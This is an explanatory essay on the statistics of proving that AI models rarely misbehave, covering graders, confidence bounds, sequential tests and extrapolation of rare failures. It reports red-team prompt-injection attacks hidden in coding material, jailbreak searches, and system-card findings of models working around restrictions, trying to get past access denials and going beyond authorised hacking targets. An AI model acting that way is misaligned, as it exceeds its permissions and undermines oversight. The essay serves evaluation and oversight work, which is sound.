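# What evidence regulators could accept for claims that an AI model almost never misbehaves

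## What a claim of rare misbehaviour says

A claim of rare misbehaviour is a developer's statement that its AI model breaks a stated rule in only a small share of uses. Such claims matter most for general-purpose models, which companies sell to many kinds of user for many tasks, such as writing code, answering medical questions and drafting letters. Developers publish rules that forbid some kinds of output, such as help with weapons or fraud, and train their models to refuse requests for such output. This training does not always work, so a regulator needs to know how often a model still misbehaves. A model misbehaves when it produces an output or takes an action that a stated grader judges to break a stated rule. The share of uses in which this happens is the failure rate.

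Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its assistant gives prohibited help in fewer than one in a million conversations, and that the assistant holds 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of one in a million, it would give prohibited help 100 times a day. At one in ten thousand, it would do so 10,000 times a day. A tester who tried a few hundred conversations would probably see no failures at either rate.

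Public claims are often much less precise than this invented one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a model that the company had "made safe for general use". OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", which compares the model with its predecessor and gives no rate. A regulator could not test either statement as it stands.

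### Five things a claim must fix

The claim that a model "almost never" misbehaves has a clear meaning only once the developer has specified what counts as misbehaviour, who or what grades it, how much use the claim covers, the distribution of inputs, and the level of confidence.

What counts as misbehaviour depends on the setting. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats safety as having more than one meaning. A hospital cares about diagnostic accuracy and privacy, a school cares about content that suits a child's age, and standards also vary with law and culture. Even under a single policy, acceptable and unacceptable replies can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the document that reports its safety tests of the model, describes a reply in which the model declined to name a drug dose for injection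 and then explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades such replies strictly, and its evaluation flagged many that actively discouraged drug use. A more lenient rule would have produced a lower failure rate from the same replies.

The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an output breaks the rule. People cannot read millions of conversations, so a model usually does most of the grading, and its mistakes can far outnumber the real failures. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand will raise about 1,000 false alarms per million conversations, which would contain only one real failure at the rate in the example. People can recheck the flagged conversations, but missed failures are harder to deal with because nobody has a reason to look at them again. Graders also change over time. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026),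 OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets evolve, so readers should not generally compare new scores directly with those in older cards.

Exposure is the number of uses over which someone counts failures, and the failure rate can depend heavily on what counts as one use. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker that hid malicious instructions in material that Fable 5.1 handled during coding tasks. By Anthropic's count, 9.26% of the attempts succeeded without an extra layer of protection, but at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic also reports that its monitoring of internal traffic caught Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (single outputs of the model). That limit is a hundred times higher than one in a million, and it leaves out anything the monitoring missed. A conversation can also contain many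 completions, so the rate per conversation could be higher.

A model's failure rate depends on its input distribution, which is the mix of requests and situations it encounters in a test or in use. An assistant that receives only requests for recipes will rarely give prohibited help, even if it is poorly trained. Developers tend to test models on inputs that are likely to cause failures. OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks from conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and it states that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Such a benchmark is good for comparing two models. To estimate how often failures occur in use, a tester has to sample the traffic that the claim covers, which means drawing conversations at random and inferring the overall rate from them.

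A claim about a failure rate needs a confidence level because a model can pass a test by luck. A model that fails once in a thousand conversations on average will pass a test of a thousand without failing more than a third of the time. Statisticians therefore report an upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate compatible with the test result at a stated confidence, usually 95%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes a very large number of conversations without a failure. Small counts can also mislead when models are compared. In a test of agents that operate a computer, two of 2,800 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Claude Opus 5, a difference that Anthropic does not distinguish from noise.

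All of this assumes a fixed product, but versions that behave differently can share a model name. SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological risk, examined several configurations of one OpenAI model before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, without the separate filtering programs, that rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Whether it was true that "the model refuses" therefore depended on which variant was tested and when.

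With these parts included, the claim in the example might read as follows. Version 3 of the assistant, with its normal safeguards on, gives help that the published usage rules forbid in fewer than one in a million conversations. The developer has 95% confidence in this limit, based on several million conversations drawn at random from ordinary traffic in March. A named grading model judged them, and people checked everything it flagged and a sample of what it passed. A regulator who still doubted the claim would know what to check.

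### Ordinary use, attack and the worst input

Even a complete claim about ordinary traffic leaves out much of what people may take "safe" to cover. Three different claims often travel under that word:

- The failure rate is low on average in ordinary use.
- The failure rate is low under attack, when a red team (people or programs that search on purpose for inputs that make a model misbehave) is doing the asking.
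- No input exists that reliably makes the model cause severe harm.

A model can have a very low average failure rate and still fail every time on a particular input. Suppose a certain phrase always makes the assistant explain how to build a weapon, and five users a day enter it. If the assistant has 100 million conversations a day, that is one failure in 20 million, so the developer's claim of fewer than one in a million could be true. If someone posts the phrase online and 10,000 people use it the next day, the failure rate rises to at least one in 10,000, although the model has not changed.

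Conversely, an assistant might give prohibited help in one in a thousand conversations, unpredictably, with no phrase that reliably triggers it. A red team looking for a reliable exploit would find none, but at 100 million conversations a day the assistant would still give prohibited help 100,000 times a day.

A misbehaviour rate measured under attack is specific to the attacker and its budget. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version of its attacker. Anthropic reports that, on the same 40 coding scenarios, the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 rose from 9.26% to 56.87%, again without the extra layer of protection. Every success in the stronger run came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives requests that Anthropic's safeguards redirect because they seem to involve cybersecurity. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful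 attack. This evidence would seem to strongly support a claim of rare misbehaviour about the model alone, but not about the product that customers use.

The number of attacks also matters. In one of OpenAI's tests against attackers who adapt over a conversation, the model succeeds only if it withstands all *n* attacks, so its score cannot rise as *n* grows.

The claim about the worst input is that no input produces the misbehaviour. One counterexample would refute this, but no number of harmless conversations can prove it. Anthropic carefully says only that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1 (a jailbreak is an input that gets round a model's refusals). This describes the result of a search, so how strong this evidence is depends on who searched, for how long and with what access.

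Developers sometimes present evidence for a narrow claim alongside a much wider one. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI tells customers that they can delegate tasks "with greater confidence" in the model's judgment. Among other tests, it cites an evaluation in which Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI explains in the system card that this evaluation planted two forbidden targets around unusually difficult hacking exercises, and that a rate of zero there does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. Indeed, when Astra met obstacles in simulated office work in another test in the same card, such as a message denying it access, it tried to get around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. Most of those situations were low-stakes.

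### Checking a published claim

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, offers a short procedure for catching mismatches of this kind. The procedure is to ask what exactly the developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. The brief concentrates on claims about capability, though its framework also covers claims about risk.

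Their worked example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They find that high scores largely support the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The same scores give weaker support to a broader claim about specialised science in general, because the test leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and asks no open-ended questions. The scores give hardly any support to a still broader claim about general reasoning.

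The same exercise can be applied to a safety score. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.53% of harmful requests on claude.ai, its consumer service, plus or minus 0.08 percentage points. Through the programming interface, without the instructions that claude.ai adds to every conversation, the figure was 94.67%. Evaluation Cards, a service that documents the quality of AI evaluations, advises in its guide for policymakers that any such score from a company be treated as "a claim, not an audited fact". But suppose the numbers are correct.

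Anthropic tested single requests, each harmful or clearly against its usage policy, in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without the additional safeguards it applies in production. The results are good evidence for the narrow claim that the model on claude.ai fails to respond harmlessly to about one in 200 single harmful requests of these kinds, by a strict standard.

A model's score on single requests is a poor guide to the wider claim that it rarely helps with harm over a whole conversation. On child safety, Fable 5.1 without the claude.ai instructions responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single requests, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of longer conversations, in which a simulated user pursued a scripted aim. On suicide and self-harm, the figures were 99.30% and 60%, with a margin of 14 points on the second. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since one bad turn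 can make a whole conversation count as a failure. With the claude.ai instructions, the conversation scores rose to 100% and 94%. Salaudeen and colleagues would call the gap between single requests and conversations a problem of external validity, meaning whether a result carries over to other settings.

The widest claim, the one in the running example, is about the failure rate across all conversations. Anthropic does not make that claim, but a hurried reader could easily mistake its 99.53% score for one. If the imaginary assistant had the same score, it would fail on 0.47% of harmful requests. Its failure rate per conversation would then depend on how many conversations contain such a request, which a test made up entirely of harmful requests cannot measure. If one conversation in 10,000 contains one, the assistant would fail in roughly one conversation in two million, and the developer's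 claim would hold. If one in 1,000 does, it would fail in roughly one in 200,000, nearly five times the limit. The strict grading and the missing safeguards suggest that the true rate is lower than this, but users who persist over many turns push it up, and the score alone is not enough to tell which effect is larger.

More testing of the same kind will not fully close the gap. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of its simulated investigations to characterise well, and it regards this as an inherent limit of behavioural testing.

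A developer who claims a one-in-a-million rate of misbehaviour needs several kinds of evidence: random tests large enough to put an upper limit on the rate, statistical extrapolation from more common failures to rarer ones, attacks by red teams whose methods the developer has not seen, test sets open to outside scrutiny, inspection by evaluators with access to the company, and records of the model's behaviour in real use. Most of this evidence is weaker if the model can distinguish tests from real use. Regulators of medical devices, vehicles and aircraft have long judged similar evidence, but for products with a much narrower purpose.

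## How many failure-free tests a claim needs

The most direct test of the developer's claim is to draw conversations at random from the traffic the claim covers, grade each one and count the failures. If we assume for now that the grader makes no mistakes and that the conversations' outcomes are independent of one another, a short calculation gives the number of conversations needed.

### The rule of three

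Let *p* be the model's true failure rate. A single random conversation is free of misbehaviour with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent conversations are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were high, such a clean result would be very unlikely. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have had a probability of only 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

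Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the equation simplifies to

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A test of 300 conversations without a failure gives an upper bound of one in 100, and a test of 3,000 gives one in 1,000. For a bound of one in a million, the developer needs 3 million conversations without a failure. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so the developer needs 4.6 million. The research organisation RAND applied similar reasoning to the number of miles an autonomous car would have to drive.

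A 95% confidence level means that a model at or above the limit will pass the test no more than 5% of the time. A model that passes is not necessarily 95% likely to be below the limit, because that probability also depends on what share of the tested models are at or above it. If every submitted model were above the limit, every pass would be a mistake.

Public test sets are far too small to support claims about rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a clean result on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, puts an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174, on the failure rate. For the largest of the eight collections in Kaur's audit, which has 2,100 items, the bound is one in 701. Evaluators can tell before running a test whether it is too small for its purpose. In an example from *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*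 (2026), zero failures on 91 programming tasks would still leave an upper bound of 3.24%, so the tasks could not show that the rate is below 3%.

### Tests that allow some failures

A rule that demands no failures at all is simple, but one unlucky conversation in 3 million sinks the test. The regulator can allow a few failures if the developer runs more conversations. The standard method for this is the Clopper-Pearson bound. If a test of *n* conversations produces *k* failures, the bound is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would have had a probability of exactly 5%. In symbols, it solves

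Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* conversations fail. With *k* = 0 this becomes the equation behind the rule of three. Statisticians call the bound exact because it uses the true distribution of the count instead of a bell curve, which fits badly when failures are few. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, write the same bound as a percentile of the beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*, which a spreadsheet can compute in one step. They use it to limit the share of attacks that a filtering model misses.

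To support a limit of one in a million at 95% confidence, a test that allows one failure needs 4.74 million conversations, and one that allows two needs 6.30 million. The table gives these sizes and the chance that a model with a failure rate well below the limit will pass.

| Failures allowed | Conversations needed at 95% confidence | Conversations needed at 99% confidence | Chance of passing the 95% test if the true rate is one in 10 million | Chance of passing the 95% test if the true rate is one in 2 million |
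|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 4.74 million | 6.64 million | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | 6.30 million | 8.41 million | 97% | 39% |
| 12 | 19.4 million | 22.8 million | over 99% | 82% |

The last two columns show the developer's risk that a good model will fail the test. The 5% error rate limits only the regulator's risk of approving a bad one. The chance that an acceptable model passes is called the power of the test. With 3 million conversations and no failures allowed, a model whose true failure rate is a tenth of the limit still fails the test about a quarter of the time. A model whose rate is half the limit fails 78% of the time. A developer who expects to be in that position should ask for the larger test, even though it costs more than six times as much.

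Requiring more failure-free conversations makes this problem worse. Kaur derives the size of a test from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be relative to the other. Suppose a regulator thinks the true failure rate is equally likely to be one in a million or half that, and considers approving the worse model 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying the better one. By Kaur's formula, the regulator should require about 9.2 million conversations without a failure. But a model with the lower rate would pass that test only 1% of the time, so a zero-failure test is the wrong way to distinguish the two rates if the difference matters.

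In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the question as a formal hypothesis test. The tester assumes that the model shows the dangerous capability at or above a threshold rate, and rejects this assumption only if it would make the test results very unlikely. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the capability is absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by their own policy claims.

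Kaur's audit estimates how often named collections of test requests would detect that a new model fails half as often as an old one. If the old model fails on 1% of requests, AdvBench would detect the improvement 22.6% of the time and HarmBench, which has 400 requests, 18.7% of the time. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 requests for each model. The failure rates are Kaur's assumptions. Comparing two models is harder than putting a limit on one model's failure rate, so these collections are better at supporting a modest claim about a single model than the percentages suggest. They still can't support a claim that a model fails only once in a million requests. Even a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would get through AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time.

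### Looking at results before the end

In a test of several million conversations, the developer and the regulator will want to look at the results as they arrive, which is harmless if they don't act on them. But suppose they agree to extend the test whenever a failure occurs, first to 4.74 million conversations and then to 6.30 million. A model whose failure rate is exactly one in a million now has three chances to pass. It will pass about 9% of the time, although each test by itself would pass it only 5% of the time.

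A sequential test allows for this from the start. One version keeps a running score that begins at 1. Each clean conversation multiplies the score by about 1.0000009, and each failure divides it by ten. Each factor is the probability of that result at a failure rate of one in 10 million, divided by its probability at a rate of one in a million. The regulator approves the model if the score reaches 20. If the model's failure rate is right at the limit of one in a million, the rare large losses cancel the many small gains on average. The chance that its score ever reaches 20 is therefore at most one in 20, or 5%, however often the regulator checks. Statisticians call such a score an e-process, and *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same guarantee to evaluate language models with fewer graded examples.

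With no failures, the score reaches 20 after 3.3 million conversations, slightly more than the fixed test requires. Each failure adds about 2.6 million conversations. A model with a true failure rate of one in 10 million would eventually pass, after 4.5 million conversations on average. A fixed test that approved the same model 99% of the time would need 7.75 million. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a similar method, the sequential probability ratio test, which adds a lower limit at which the tester gives up. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

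No rule for stopping early can reduce the number of tests needed below about 3 million, because a model whose failure rate is right at the limit would be too likely to get through a shorter run without a failure.

### Many rules and many versions

A regulator may want a separate limit for each of the many things a developer's usage policy forbids. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that 20 independent tests at the 5% level will produce one false positive on average. So if 20 kinds of misbehaviour by the assistant each occurred at exactly its limit, the developer could expect to certify one of them wrongly.

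The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 20 rules, each test gets an error rate of 0.25% instead of 5%, and the number of clean conversations needed rises from 3.0 million to 6.0 million. With 100 rules, it is 7.6 million. The total grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the error rate, and because a grader can check the same conversations against every rule. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a version based on a correction by Simes. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) defends Bonferroni because it gives a valid interval for every quantity and combines easily with sequential monitoring, although other corrections have more power.

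Whether a correction is needed depends on the decision. If the developer publishes a list of behaviours shown to be rare, the correction limits the chance that anything on the list is wrong. If the regulator approves the model only when it passes all 20 tests, no correction is needed, because a model that exceeds even one limit must still pass the test for that behaviour. But the developer's risk is then severe. Suppose each of the 20 failure rates is one in 10 million and the failures occur independently. In 3 million conversations the assistant will produce six failures on average, and it will pass all 20 zero-failure tests only about once in 400 attempts. A single limit on all prohibited help, as in the running example, avoids this problem, but one severe kind of failure could then account for all the failures allowed.

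The same reasoning applies to versions of a model. A developer that tests ten versions and submits the one that passes has had ten chances to pass by luck. Jawad and colleagues have the same problem when they choose among many sets of instructions for their filtering model. They generate the candidates from one dataset, test them on another and apply the Bonferroni correction across all of them. A regulator can ask for this correction only if it knows how many versions the developer tried. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends that researchers fix the analysis in advance and report every configuration, including the unfavourable ones.

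### Why 3 million answers can be worth 59,000

The arithmetic so far assumes independent draws. A developer might instead collect 30,000 prompts and have the model answer each one 100 times, which also makes 3 million answers. But if the model refuses a prompt once, it will probably refuse it again, so the later answers to the same prompt add little evidence.

The usual adjustment is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have with independent draws. For groups of equal size *m*, it is approximately

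1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. It runs from 0, when answers to one prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, to 1, when a prompt either always fails or never does. With 100 answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 50.5. Dividing 3 million by 50.5 leaves about 59,000 independent tests, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound near one in 20,000. The developer's claim was one in a million.

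More answers to the same prompts would barely help, so adding new prompts is much more useful. As the number of answers per prompt grows, each prompt's value approaches that of 1/*ρ* independent tests, which is 2 in this example, so 30,000 prompts can never count for more than 60,000 independent tests.

Kaur warns that putting this adjusted number into the usual formulas is only a rough approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model. This gives each prompt its own elicitation probability, the chance that the AI model misbehaves when it answers the prompt once, and assumes that these probabilities follow a beta distribution. For the 30,000 prompts, with the same correlation of 0.5, it gives an upper bound of about one in 52,000. The design effect's bound of one in 20,000 is right for a different pattern with the same correlation, in which one prompt in 10,000 produces misbehaviour half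 the time and the others never do. The bound therefore depends on how elicitation probabilities vary between prompts, and a test without failures gives almost no information about that. A cautious regulator would use the weaker bound of one in 20,000.

Prompts can also resemble one another, because test writers often produce many from one template or take them from a few sources. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between results from the same template, the design effect is 3.4, so the test provides only as much information as one with less than a third as many independent prompts. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that benchmarks often have only 2 to 10 sources, and that with so few, the standard corrections make results look more precise than they are. A pilot may not help, because pilots are usually too small to measure the correlation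 well.

Published safety reports rarely contain enough detail to make these adjustments. Kaur reviewed nine documents from leading developers. None described how the tests depended on one another, and only one result, in the report on Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, included the exact numbers of both failures and tests. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and on four prompts the grader judged at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a failure rate per prompt of 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, however, and the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24%, if one response failed on each of the four prompts, to 1.2%, if all five did.

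Random sampling from real traffic avoids most of this problem. If the developer draws 3 million conversations at random from one day's 100 million, the draws are independent even when many users send similar requests. But the resulting bound applies only to that day. A claim about a whole year needs draws from many days, because what people ask can change overnight.

Collections of harmful requests cannot replace such a sample. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, prompts within the collections resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. That is unsurprising given their purpose, and the collections may well be closer to what attackers send, which Kaur did not measure.

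### Mistakes by the grader

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, combine a grader's misses and false alarms in one equation:

flagged rate = *f* + (*d* − *f*) × true failure rate

Here *d* is the detection rate, the share of real failures that the grader flags, and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless conversations it flags. The method estimates both from a small set of examples that people have labelled, applies the grader to a much larger set, and tightens the pass mark to allow for uncertainty in the estimates.

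The number of clean conversations a claim needs is inversely proportional to the share of failures the grader catches. If the grader catches half, a clean test of 3 million conversations bounds the true failure rate at one in 500,000. Supporting a claim of one in a million would take 6 million clean conversations, or 15 million if the grader caught only a fifth of failures. A catch rate that low is realistic for some uses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that graded automated agents handling customer transactions. It recognised only about a fifth of the defect patterns, and in one batch it flagged nothing. The standard correction for grader error rescales the number of flags, so it cannot recover the true rate when there are none.

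The developer can still put an upper bound on the failure rate if someone has measured the grader's detection rate separately. If people write 36 conversations that clearly break the rules, mix them into the test, and the grader flags all 36, the zero-failure calculation gives a detection rate of at least 90%, with 97.5% confidence. The developer can use the remaining 2.5% of permitted error for the main test, which then needs 4.1 million conversations without a failure. Measuring the detection rate this way takes little work, but the planted failures may be easier to spot than the ones the model produces by itself, and if real failures are so rare, nobody has many genuine examples to plant.

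False alarms are a worse problem for any method that relies on statistical correction alone. Suppose a grader has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. It flags 0.1% of conversations if the assistant never misbehaves, and 0.10009% if the assistant misbehaves at exactly the limit of one in a million. To tell these apart, the tester has to know the false-alarm rate to within less than one in a million. By Feng and colleagues' formula, people would have to label more than 3 billion harmless conversations to give an assistant that never misbehaves an even chance of passing. The formula relies on approximations that they acknowledge may be less precise for rare failures, but the figure shows the scale of the problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about rare violations on online platforms,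 where uncertainty about the false-alarm rate dominates the error.

Having people recheck every flagged conversation is much more practical. At five minutes each, the roughly 3,000 false alarms in a test of 3 million conversations would take 250 hours. A strict grader that flags too much is therefore better than a lenient one, if reviewers can keep up and do not start dismissing flags out of habit.

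Asking the same model to grade each conversation several times is of limited use, because a grader that misses a failure once will usually miss it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured the correlation between repeated judgments of the same item. On one dataset, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the grading model and its instructions, so ten judgments were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

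### After a failure

Suppose the assistant gives prohibited help during the test, and the developer retrains it to refuse that request. The results so far come from the old version, so a regulator who wants evidence about the new version would seem to have good reason to discard them and restart the test.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied how long the next test should be when software fails a test and the fault is removed. One of them had taken part in discussions about the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The operator offered to show, with 99% confidence, that the software would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, which required 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. If the software failed, the operator would have to remove the fault, and the regulator would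 count only failure-free operation after the repair.

Littlewood and Wright show that repeating the original test after a failure can be too lenient, because it ignores what the failure revealed about the software. Even a system that was never repaired would eventually pass if it took the same test enough times. They propose a Bayesian rule that starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely and then updates on all the results, including failures. It requires a longer failure-free run after an early failure than after a late one. If the system fails on the first demand, the repaired system must complete another 6,634 without a failure. The number falls to 5,635 after a failure on the 1,000th demand and to 2,033 after one on the 4,602nd. For a limit of one in a million, all these numbers would be about a thousand times larger.

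Littlewood and Wright prefer a stricter version, which sets a target for future performance rather than for the failure rate, such as a 99% probability of no failure in the next 46 demands. This also takes about 4,600 demands without a failure at first, but any failure, however late, makes the next test longer than the original. They argue that such predictions are closer to what a regulator wants to know, since high confidence that the failure rate is below a limit does not show how a system will perform over a given period.

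If the assistant completes 3 million conversations without a failure, the same Bayesian calculation gives it only a 3% chance of getting through the next day's 100 million without one, and the expected number of failures is about 33. This result depends heavily on treating all failure rates as equally likely beforehand. Conservative Bayesian inference instead uses the least favourable assumption that fits what the assessor already believes. Even so, a passed test does not guarantee that the assistant will give no prohibited help.

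Littlewood and Wright assume in both rules that a repair leaves the software at least as reliable as before. They acknowledge that a bad repair could make it much worse, but leave this out of their calculations. The omission is more serious for a language model than for a shutdown system, because retraining changes numerical weights that the model uses for all its answers, so correcting one kind of reply may alter unrelated ones. The rules also have the problem of repeated chances described above, so a regulator who wants a guaranteed 5% error rate would also need a sequential test.

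After retraining, the safest course is to start a new count and require at least as many clean conversations as before, or more if the failure came early. If the developer instead adds a filter that can only block an answer and end the conversation, the earlier clean conversations remain valid evidence, because the filter cannot create prohibited help where there was none. The developer could then continue towards a total of 4.74 million conversations with one failure, provided the test plan had allowed for it.

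### What a test would cost

The price of 3 million conversations depends mostly on their length. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is usually shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. A short exchange with 1,000 tokens in and 500 out costs 2.8 cents, so 3 million of them cost $84,000. If the same model grades each exchange, reading 2,000 tokens and writing 100, that adds $60,000. The total is $144,000, plus the time of the people who review the exchanges it flags. For the previous generation of models, Anthropic charged half the standard price when customers could wait for results in batches. The same discount would bring the total to $72,000. A developer testing its own model also pays less than the list price, and if it samples conversations that users have already had, it pays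 only for grading.

Running 3 million tests is cheap for a large AI company. Kaur uses 100,000 independent tests as an example of what is feasible, but a developer could afford many times that number if the conversations are short. It is harder to find 3 million conversations that are independent and typical of real use, and a grader that would detect a failure in any of them.

Long tasks cost much more to test. An agent that reads a million tokens and writes 50,000 while working on a software project costs $10 per task at list prices, before any discount for text that it reads repeatedly. Three million such tasks would cost $30 million, and the developer might have to pay again after every repair. Even for short conversations, a stricter claim of at most one failure in a billion would require 3 billion tests and about $144 million, unless the developer can use a method such as importance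 sampling, which tests failure-prone inputs more often than they normally occur and then corrects for the oversampling.

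## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

The two main ways to estimate failure rates too low to measure with a random test of practical size are importance sampling and extrapolation. In extrapolation, a tester measures how close the model comes to failing on common prompts and extends the pattern to rarer ones. Both methods need fewer tests because they assume something about failures that nobody has seen, so a regulator needs to know what the assumption is and whether anyone can check it.

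### Extrapolating from near misses

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and prohibited help the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. When the model always used the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

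A prompt's elicitation probability is therefore more informative than a single answer, because it can be high or low even when every answer in the test was a refusal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to forecast failures in five steps:

1. Draw prompts at random from the traffic and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p* and spreads out the very small probabilities.
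3. Take the ten highest scores, and note what share *S* of prompts scores at least that high. In a test of 1,000 prompts, this is about one in 1,000 for the highest score and one in 100 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log *S* = *a* × score + *b*, where *a* is negative because high scores are rare.
5. Extend the line to the size of the deployment. Among *n* prompts, the highest score should be near the point where *S* = 1/*n*, which is −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. Then convert that score back to a probability.

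Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, is the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which log *S* is close to a straight line at high scores.

Suppose the developer in the running example tests 1,000 prompts, and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The highest-scoring prompt elicits prohibited help once in 1,000 answers, and the tenth-highest once in 10,000.

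| How rare the prompt is | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.65 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | −1.07 | 5% | forecast |
| 1 in 100 million | −0.49 | 19% | forecast |

If the developer took one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, it would very probably see no failures. But the failure rate is the average elicitation probability over all prompts, and the top 1% of prompts alone would bring it to about five in a million. More than half of that comes from prompts rarer than any in the test. The claim of fewer than one failure in a million would be false, and the forecast would have shown this even if the developer had observed no failures.

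Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models, all from 2024. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions. They then measured each prompt's probability of producing one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, because this can be calculated from the model's token probabilities in a single pass. They fitted the line to 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

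The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the tenfold range must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment, which is closer to what the developer claims. With 1,000 test prompts, those forecasts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

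A developer can use these results as a warning of trouble, but they are too uncertain to certify a limit. A regulator who relied on such forecasts would be too optimistic about a third of the time, and the forecasts have no upper confidence bound. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make.

A fixed sentence is also a narrow measure of misbehaviour, because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term anywhere in the answer. Their forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. The method also worked fairly well without hostile prompts. Jones and colleagues varied the background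 instructions given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average.

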